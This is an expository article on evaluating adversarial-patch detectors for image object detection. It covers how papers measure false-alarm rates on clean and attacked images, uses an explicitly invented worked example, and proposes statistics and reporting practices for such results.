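Some papers report a "false positive rate" that they measure on attacked images. One is *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, which presents APEX, a 2026 defence that locates patches and paints over them. The paper counts a false positive when the area marked outside the real patches exceeds a set share of the whole image, and it tries limits of 1%, 3% and 5%.

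By this measure, APEX had false-positive rates of 5.6% for patches with abstract patterns, 11.5% for naturalistic patches and 19.5% for patches in infrared images. The paper does not state which of the three limits applies to these figures. They measure how often APEX damages a substantial part of an attacked image outside the patch, which matters for repair. They are not false-alarm rates, because every image contains a patch.

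The rate on clean images could be higher or lower. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, 1% of the area is 3,072 pixels, or a square about 55 pixels wide. A wrongly marked region smaller than that does not count as a false positive, but on a clean image it would still trigger a repair. Wang and colleagues separately test how well APEX finds patches smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. If APEX marked a harmless logo of that size, the error would not count even under the strictest limit.

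APEX's method of choosing suspicious pixels could also cause more errors on clean images. It crops the image around possible people, gives each pixel an anomaly score, and keeps roughly the 15% with the highest scores. The patch should account for many of these pixels in an attacked image, but in a clean image they all belong to harmless content. APEX then divides the picture into segments and marks those with more than 70% of their area among the suspicious pixels, after filtering out small fragments. This step may leave most harmless content unmarked, but it could still mark a printed logo on a plain shirt. Measuring how often that happens would require a test on clean images.

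Image content also affects these region errors. Wang and colleagues added patches to abstract paintings of people and measured a false-positive rate of 27.5%, with more errors in some styles than others, especially around faces. They also photographed people wearing a patch on black, striped and checked clothing, and attacks succeeded in 4.0%, 6.3% and 7.0% of cases respectively. Photographs of the same clothes without the patch would have made a useful set of hard clean images.

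PAD, a defence that marks patches using differences in meaning and position within the picture, makes a more worrying error by mistaking people for patches, which stops the object detector from finding them. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with digitally pasted patches, PAD had the second-highest average precision for people among nine defences, at 76.1%. Several others overtook it in photographs of printed patches because, as its masks showed, it often removed the patch but also masked people.

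Wang and colleagues also saw PAD cover parts of people's bodies in their own photographs. They blame this for its weaker results at three metres, where attacks on one object detector succeeded in 8.3% of cases with PAD and 0.9% with Jedi. Two teams using different cameras and scenes have found the same weakness, but both saw it in attacked images, and neither measured how often PAD marks people in clean ones. Since the error concerns the person and not the patch, it probably occurs in clean images too, but a test set of furniture and landscapes would not reveal it.

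### Matched and independent clean images

Chen and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both used matched clean images, which show the same scenes as the attacked images but without the patch. Matching keeps a detector from telling the two groups apart by scenery, camera or light, and it lets a tester check whether the patch caused an alarm. Suppose a detector raises alarms on 950 of 1,000 attacked images and on 30 of their clean counterparts. If it also raises alarms on those 30 scenes with the patch, the patch made the difference in only 920 scenes. With independent clean images, the tester would know the 95% and 3% alarm rates but not how many of the 950 alarms would have occurred without the patch.

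Matching clean images to attacked ones does not make the false-alarm rate more accurate, and can bias it, because the attack determines which scenes enter the clean set. Feng and colleagues adjusted the position, size and angle of their patches to get as many attacked images as possible, then used the originals of those images as the clean set. Their main tests concern attacks on people, so the set presumably contains few empty corridors. A camera that mostly records empty corridors would produce fewer faint boxes and probably a false-alarm rate below 4.9%, while one facing a crowded platform might produce a much higher rate.

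Independent clean images avoid this selection if the tester draws them at random from what the camera records. Such a sample can include empty rooms, crowds, bad weather and posters in their usual proportions. But if the clean images come from a different source than the attacked images, a detector may separate the two groups by camera or file format, which would inflate its AUC. Drawing both groups from the same collection, as Kumar and Agarwal did, reduces this risk.

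Matched clean images can also lack harmless objects that resemble a patch. For their physical tests, Feng and colleagues photographed people holding a printed patch, and took clean photographs of people holding no printed card at all. A detector that raised an alarm on any brightly printed card would therefore get a perfect score. Pasting patches digitally creates the same problem, because the original photograph has no pasted rectangle.

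A third version of each scene, with a harmless print of the same size in the same place as the patch, would show whether the detector is responding to something specific to the patch. If it raises an alarm on both the patch and the harmless print, posters and printed shirts could also set it off.

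## How to report a detector when clean images are scarce

A paper could report only that the invented detector was 95.2% accurate on 8,800 images, which means it made 424 errors. Even a reader who knew that 800 of the images were clean couldn't tell how many errors were false alarms, so the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 53%. A useful report needs only a few more lines, and researchers in related fields have already worked out most of what those lines should include.

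### Practice in related fields

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which tests ten methods for spotting manipulated images, argues against reporting accuracy alone. A detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it never raises a false alarm, but useless if it flags many clean images. The paper recommends reporting both error rates, or at least the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

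In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist for testing defences. They list failing to report accuracy on clean images among the flaws that can invalidate a paper's claims, and they ask for a ROC curve from any defence that rejects inputs. They set no minimum number of clean images and do not discuss confidence intervals. They say average-case performance is often easy to measure by sampling a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, but a few hundred is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Their ROC curve shows how clean accuracy falls as a defence rejects more inputs. Clean accuracy can mix false alarms with misclassifications, so a patch detector's curve should show the false-alarm rate itself.

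Low false-positive rates matter just as much in membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. The attack gives each record a score and compares it with a threshold, so it has the same two error rates as a patch detector. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) examined a simple attack that had a balanced accuracy of 60% but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They recommend plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as 10% to 100%. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on such attacks, still uses the detection rate and partial AUC at low false-positive rates as its main measures.

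This approach suits patch detectors only if there are enough clean images. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 records from outside the training set in their running example, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% meant 25 errors. With 800 clean images, the same rate means less than one error. The two tasks also require different success rates, because a patch detector that catches one patch in 1,000 is useless, while an attack that reliably exposes one person in 1,000 has breached someone's privacy.

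Biometrics has a standard for similar tests, such as whether a fingerprint scanner can tell real fingers from fakes. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines one error rate for genuine users flagged as attackers and another for attacks accepted as genuine. The second is calculated separately for each "species" of attack, meaning fakes made by the same method.

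An example in the standard shows why. In a test with ten species, one system catches every attack from nine and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another catches 85% of attacks from each species. The first system has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. If attackers had no access to that species, the first system would be the better choice.

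Under the standard's definition, the patch equivalent of a species would probably be an attack method, with individual patches as examples of it. Zheng and colleagues used 13 methods to make APDE's 94 patches, so a results table could have 13 rows or 94.

In ordinary biometric testing, according to ISO/IEC, the test subjects represent the intended users, and a different group should give similar error rates. Clean images fit this assumption less well because they are less uniform. Jujutsu's first stage, for example, had a false-alarm rate of zero on faces and about 9% on one collection of objects. A patch detector's report therefore needs to break down false alarms by kind of clean image as well as detections by kind of patch.

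### A reporting procedure

The report should begin with the numbers of clean images, attacked images and source images. The number of clean images limits how precisely the test can measure the false-alarm rate, and the number of source images shows how many of the results are independent. Readers also need the ratio of attacked to clean images to interpret accuracy or average precision. The report should also list any images that the tester left out, such as those the detector failed to process. ISO/IEC define a separate rate for genuine users who get no response from the system, so that such cases are still reported.

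The tester should fix the alarm threshold before scoring any test images, then report the target false-alarm rate, the number of calibration images and the rule that produced the threshold. A tester who chooses the threshold on the test images has to disclose this. An ordinary confidence interval around the resulting false-alarm rate would then be misleading, because the formula assumes a threshold fixed in advance.

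A report should give false alarms as a count over a total, with a confidence interval. A rate of 3.0% could mean 2 false alarms on 66 clean images or 24 on 800. With the counts, readers can calculate whichever interval they prefer and combine results from several tests. The report should also state the type of interval and its confidence level. If several clean images come from the same source photograph, the interval must account for that.

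The next figure to report is the detection rate for each type of patch, including the worst, since an attacker would look for the patch that is hardest to detect. Kumar and Agarwal report that one version of their detector had an average accuracy of 85% on nine unfamiliar patches, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If that standard deviation describes the spread between the nine patches, accuracy on the hardest one could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 80%.

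The lowest of several measured detection rates tends to be below the true rate for that patch. If a detector's true rate were 95% for each of ten patches, and the tester used 800 independent images per patch, the lowest measured rate would average about 93.8%. Reporting every patch's rate with its confidence interval helps readers judge whether the worst result is lower than chance would explain.

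One row should cover patches made to evade the detector. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attacks to be of very limited use. This row needs no new false-alarm measurement, because one result applies to every attack in the table as long as the detector and its threshold stay the same. When Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN against patches designed to evade it, they left out the false-positive rate because the new patches could not affect it.

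The ROC curve needs an uncertainty band and a mark at 1/n, the lowest nonzero false-alarm rate that a test with n clean images can measure. That rate is 0.125% for 800 images and 1.5% for 66. The band is especially important on a logarithmic axis, which enlarges the part of the curve with the lowest false-alarm rates. For a threshold with one false alarm in 800 images, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.003% to 0.7%, which spans more than two powers of ten. A logarithmic axis also has no zero, so the detection rate at zero false alarms should be stated beside the plot.

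The report should then give precision at several assumed prevalences, such as one attacked image in 100, in 1,000 and in 10,000. Carlini and colleagues prefer error rates to precision in membership inference partly because the prevalence is often unknown. Using several prevalences avoids relying on a single guess, and repeating the calculation at both ends of the interval for the false-alarm rate shows how uncertain each precision figure is.

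Finally, the tester should publish every image's score, source photograph, patch type if any, and the collection it came from. Other researchers can then try different thresholds, resample by source or compare two detectors image by image. Leaving out detailed results can limit later comparisons. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) compares the claims made for 14 detectors with the robustness of ordinary classifiers, which requires pairs of false-positive and false-negative rates. The paper focuses on detectors with more complete results because a single AUC was not enough to derive a useful bound.

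Scores are easier to release than code, and they don't reveal private photographs. But they can't replace code, because nobody can use them to test a detector on new images or attacks. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had no public code, so the researchers had to rebuild them. Carlini and colleagues mention an analysis in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them.

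### What adds evidence about false alarms

Several common ways of balancing a test set change a detector's measured accuracy without adding evidence about false alarms. The table shows their effect on the invented detector's results. In the last row, we assume that new photographs would produce false alarms at the same rate.

| Change to the test set | Accuracy | False alarms | Valid 95% interval for the false-alarm rate |
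|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 24 of 800 | 2.0% to 4.4% |
| Keep only 800 random attacked images | About 96.0% | 24 of 800 | 2.0% to 4.4% |
| Include each clean image ten times | 96.0% | 240 of 8,000, from 800 photographs | 2.0% to 4.4% |
| Give each clean image ten times the weight | 96.0% | 24 of 800 | 2.0% to 4.4% |
| Add 7,200 independent clean photographs | 96.0% | 240 of 8,000 | 2.6% to 3.4% |

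All four changes produce the same accuracy, but only the new photographs justify a narrower interval. Duplicating images is the most misleading, because software that treats the copies as independent also returns the narrower interval of 2.6% to 3.4%. Weighting can still correct for an unrepresentative mix of scenes, but the correction is only as reliable as the measured rate for each kind of scene.

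Altered copies of clean photographs can be used to test whether an alteration causes false alarms. Suppose the detector raises 24 false alarms on 800 photographs and 60 on the same photographs with added noise. Because the scenes are identical, the increase is good evidence that noise causes false alarms. But the copies contain no new posters or hedges, so they reveal little about how the detector would respond to other scenes. The report should list each alteration separately, because rejecting very noisy inputs is acceptable in some settings, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but not in others.

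For digital benchmarks, new clean photographs are easy to get. ImageNet's validation set alone had 46,000 unused images after Kumar and Agarwal built their dataset. Testers can add photographs to a benchmark's clean set if they draw them at random from the same collection and apply the same selection rules. The report should also give the result on the original clean images so that readers can compare it with earlier papers.

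### External clean images

Results on photographs from another collection need a separate line, because the false-alarm rate may differ there. Suppose the invented detector also raises 210 false alarms on 5,000 clean COCO photographs, a rate of 4.2% with an interval from 3.7% to 4.8%. Pooling these with the 24 false alarms on 800 ImageNet photographs would give a rate of 4.0%, which mostly reflects COCO because COCO supplied more images.

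The two results are more informative when reported separately. The gap of 1.2 percentage points is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but a rate of 10% on COCO would have been a clear warning. For a detector meant for shops or roads, the most useful external set would be clean images from that setting.

The tester should use the same threshold on the external images as on the benchmark, because adjusting it for each collection would hide the difference the test is meant to find. Resizing and file compression should also match, since a detector may react to compression artifacts. The tester should choose the collections before scoring any images and report on all of them, including those with bad results.

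External clean images should stay out of the benchmark's AUC, which a detector could otherwise raise just by recognising the collection.

### The invented result in full

Suppose the invented benchmark has 800 attacked images for each of ten patches, and one patch accounts for 280 of the 400 missed attacks. Suppose also that the tester set the threshold on 800 other clean photographs. A full report could then read as follows.

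> The test set contains 800 clean ImageNet photographs and 8,000 attacked images, made by pasting each of ten patches into each of another 800 photographs. The tester excluded no images. Before the test, they set the alarm threshold at the 30th-highest score among 800 separate clean photographs, a rule with at most a 5% chance of giving a false-alarm rate above 5%. The detector raised 24 false alarms on the 800 clean test images (3.0%, 95% Wilson interval 2.0% to 4.4%) and, at the same threshold, 210 on 5,000 clean COCO photographs (4.2%, 3.7% to 4.8%). It caught 520 of 800 attacks with the hardest patch (65.0%, 61.6% to 68.2%) and 7,080 of 7,200 with the other nine (98.3%), an average of 95.0% over all ten. Precision would be 24% (18% to 32%) with one attacked image in 100, 3.1% (2.1% to 4.5%) with one in 1,000, and 0.3% (0.2% to 0.5%) with one in 10,000. These ranges reflect the uncertainty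 in the ImageNet false-alarm rate. The ROC curve has no measured points between false-alarm rates of zero and 0.125%. A public file lists the score, source photograph and patch type of every image, and a supplementary table gives the results for each patch.

The detector has two weaknesses that were not visible from its accuracy of 95.2%. It misses one patch about a third of the time, and an attacker who reads the report will choose that patch. Most of its alarms would also be false at each of the three prevalences. If every attacker used the hardest patch to detect, precision at one attacked image in 1,000 would fall from 3.1% to 2.1%.

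The report gives no interval for the detection rate against future patches, because ten patches chosen by a benchmark's builders are not a random sample of what attackers will make. ISO/IEC take the same view of fake fingerprints and caution against applying error rates from one set of attacks to another.

### No false alarms on 66 clean images

Now suppose the test has only 66 clean images and 660 attacked ones, 66 for each patch. The detector raises no false alarms and catches 627 of the attacked images, again 95%. Accuracy is 95.5%, slightly higher than before, and a researcher might be tempted to advertise a false-alarm rate of zero.

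The detector raised no false alarms on 66 clean images, which shows only that its rate on similar images is below 4.4%, with 95% confidence. A result of 24 false alarms on 800 images would give about the same upper limit, but it would also rule out very low rates. The 66-image test is too small to distinguish an excellent detector from a mediocre one. A detector with a true rate of 1% would raise no false alarms on 66 clean images about half the time.

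Several claims that would look natural in an abstract have to go:

- *The false-alarm rate is below 1%.* A bound that low would take 299 clean images without a false alarm.
- *The detector catches 95% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.* The lowest rate above zero that the test can measure is 1.5%, so it has no point at 1%.
- *Every alarm is correct.* With one attacked image in 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 4.4% would mean a precision of about 2%.
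- *The detector raises fewer false alarms than its rival.* On the same 66 images, the rival would need at least six false alarms, a rate of 9%, before McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.05.

A small test can still reveal a large weakness. If the detector caught 43 of the 66 images attacked with the hardest patch, the confidence interval would run from 53% to 76%, well below the 98% for the other nine patches. However, a small test can't establish that false alarms are rare.

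The tester also has to decide how to use the 66 images. Using them all for the final test, as here, leaves none for setting the threshold. If the threshold was set on another collection, the report should name that collection. If it was set on these 66 images, the tester can't report even the 4.4% bound.

### Objections and minimum reports

The most common practical objection to reporting these figures is lack of space. Carlini and colleagues mention the eight-page limit of many conference papers as a reason to release code, which can supply details that don't fit. The essential figures for a patch detector fit on one line: "False alarms 24/800 (95% interval 2.0% to 4.4%), threshold fixed in advance; detection 95.0%, hardest patch 65.0%." Since the false-alarm result is the same for every attack, it needs only one entry in a large table. The ROC curve, the precision figures and the results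 for individual patches can go in a supplement, with the scores in a separate file.

Researchers can keep their results comparable with older papers by reporting the old measure alongside the new ones. *LeakBoost* includes the full AUC for this reason, but treats it as supplementary. At a minimum, a patch paper should report the older metric on the original test split and the false-alarm count on its clean images. If the older detector is available, the paper should also run it on the same clean images, because readers can't tell from two published accuracies which detector raises fewer false alarms.

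Physical photography is a more serious constraint, because every clean image takes time on location. But a modest number of clean photographs would have added little work to a project like APRICOT, whose 20 volunteers each visited at least five public places. One clean photograph per volunteer at each place would have produced at least 100, adding about a tenth to the collection. If a detector raised no false alarms on 100 such photographs, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be about 3%.

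Ten clean photographs from the same spot would add much less evidence than photographs from ten different places. A report on a physical test should give at least the number of scenes, clean photographs and false alarms, with an upper bound on the false-alarm rate if there were no false alarms. Results from a larger external set can be added on a separate line. A team with no clean photographs from the test locations should state that it has not measured the false-alarm rate there.

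Missed attacks can matter more than false alarms. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, the invented detector raises about 600 false alarms for every missed patch. In a car, one missed patch could easily do more harm than 600 brief warnings, though the balance might be different if each false alarm made the car brake. But Carlini and colleagues point out that when attacks are very rare and do little harm, any loss of performance on clean inputs may be unacceptable.

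Even when missed attacks are much more harmful than false alarms, an operator needs the false-alarm rate to decide how far to lower the threshold. The minimum report in this case gives the result on the hardest patch first, then the false-alarm count at the same threshold. It should also give both figures for at least one lower threshold, so that the operator can see how many extra false alarms come with each additional detection.
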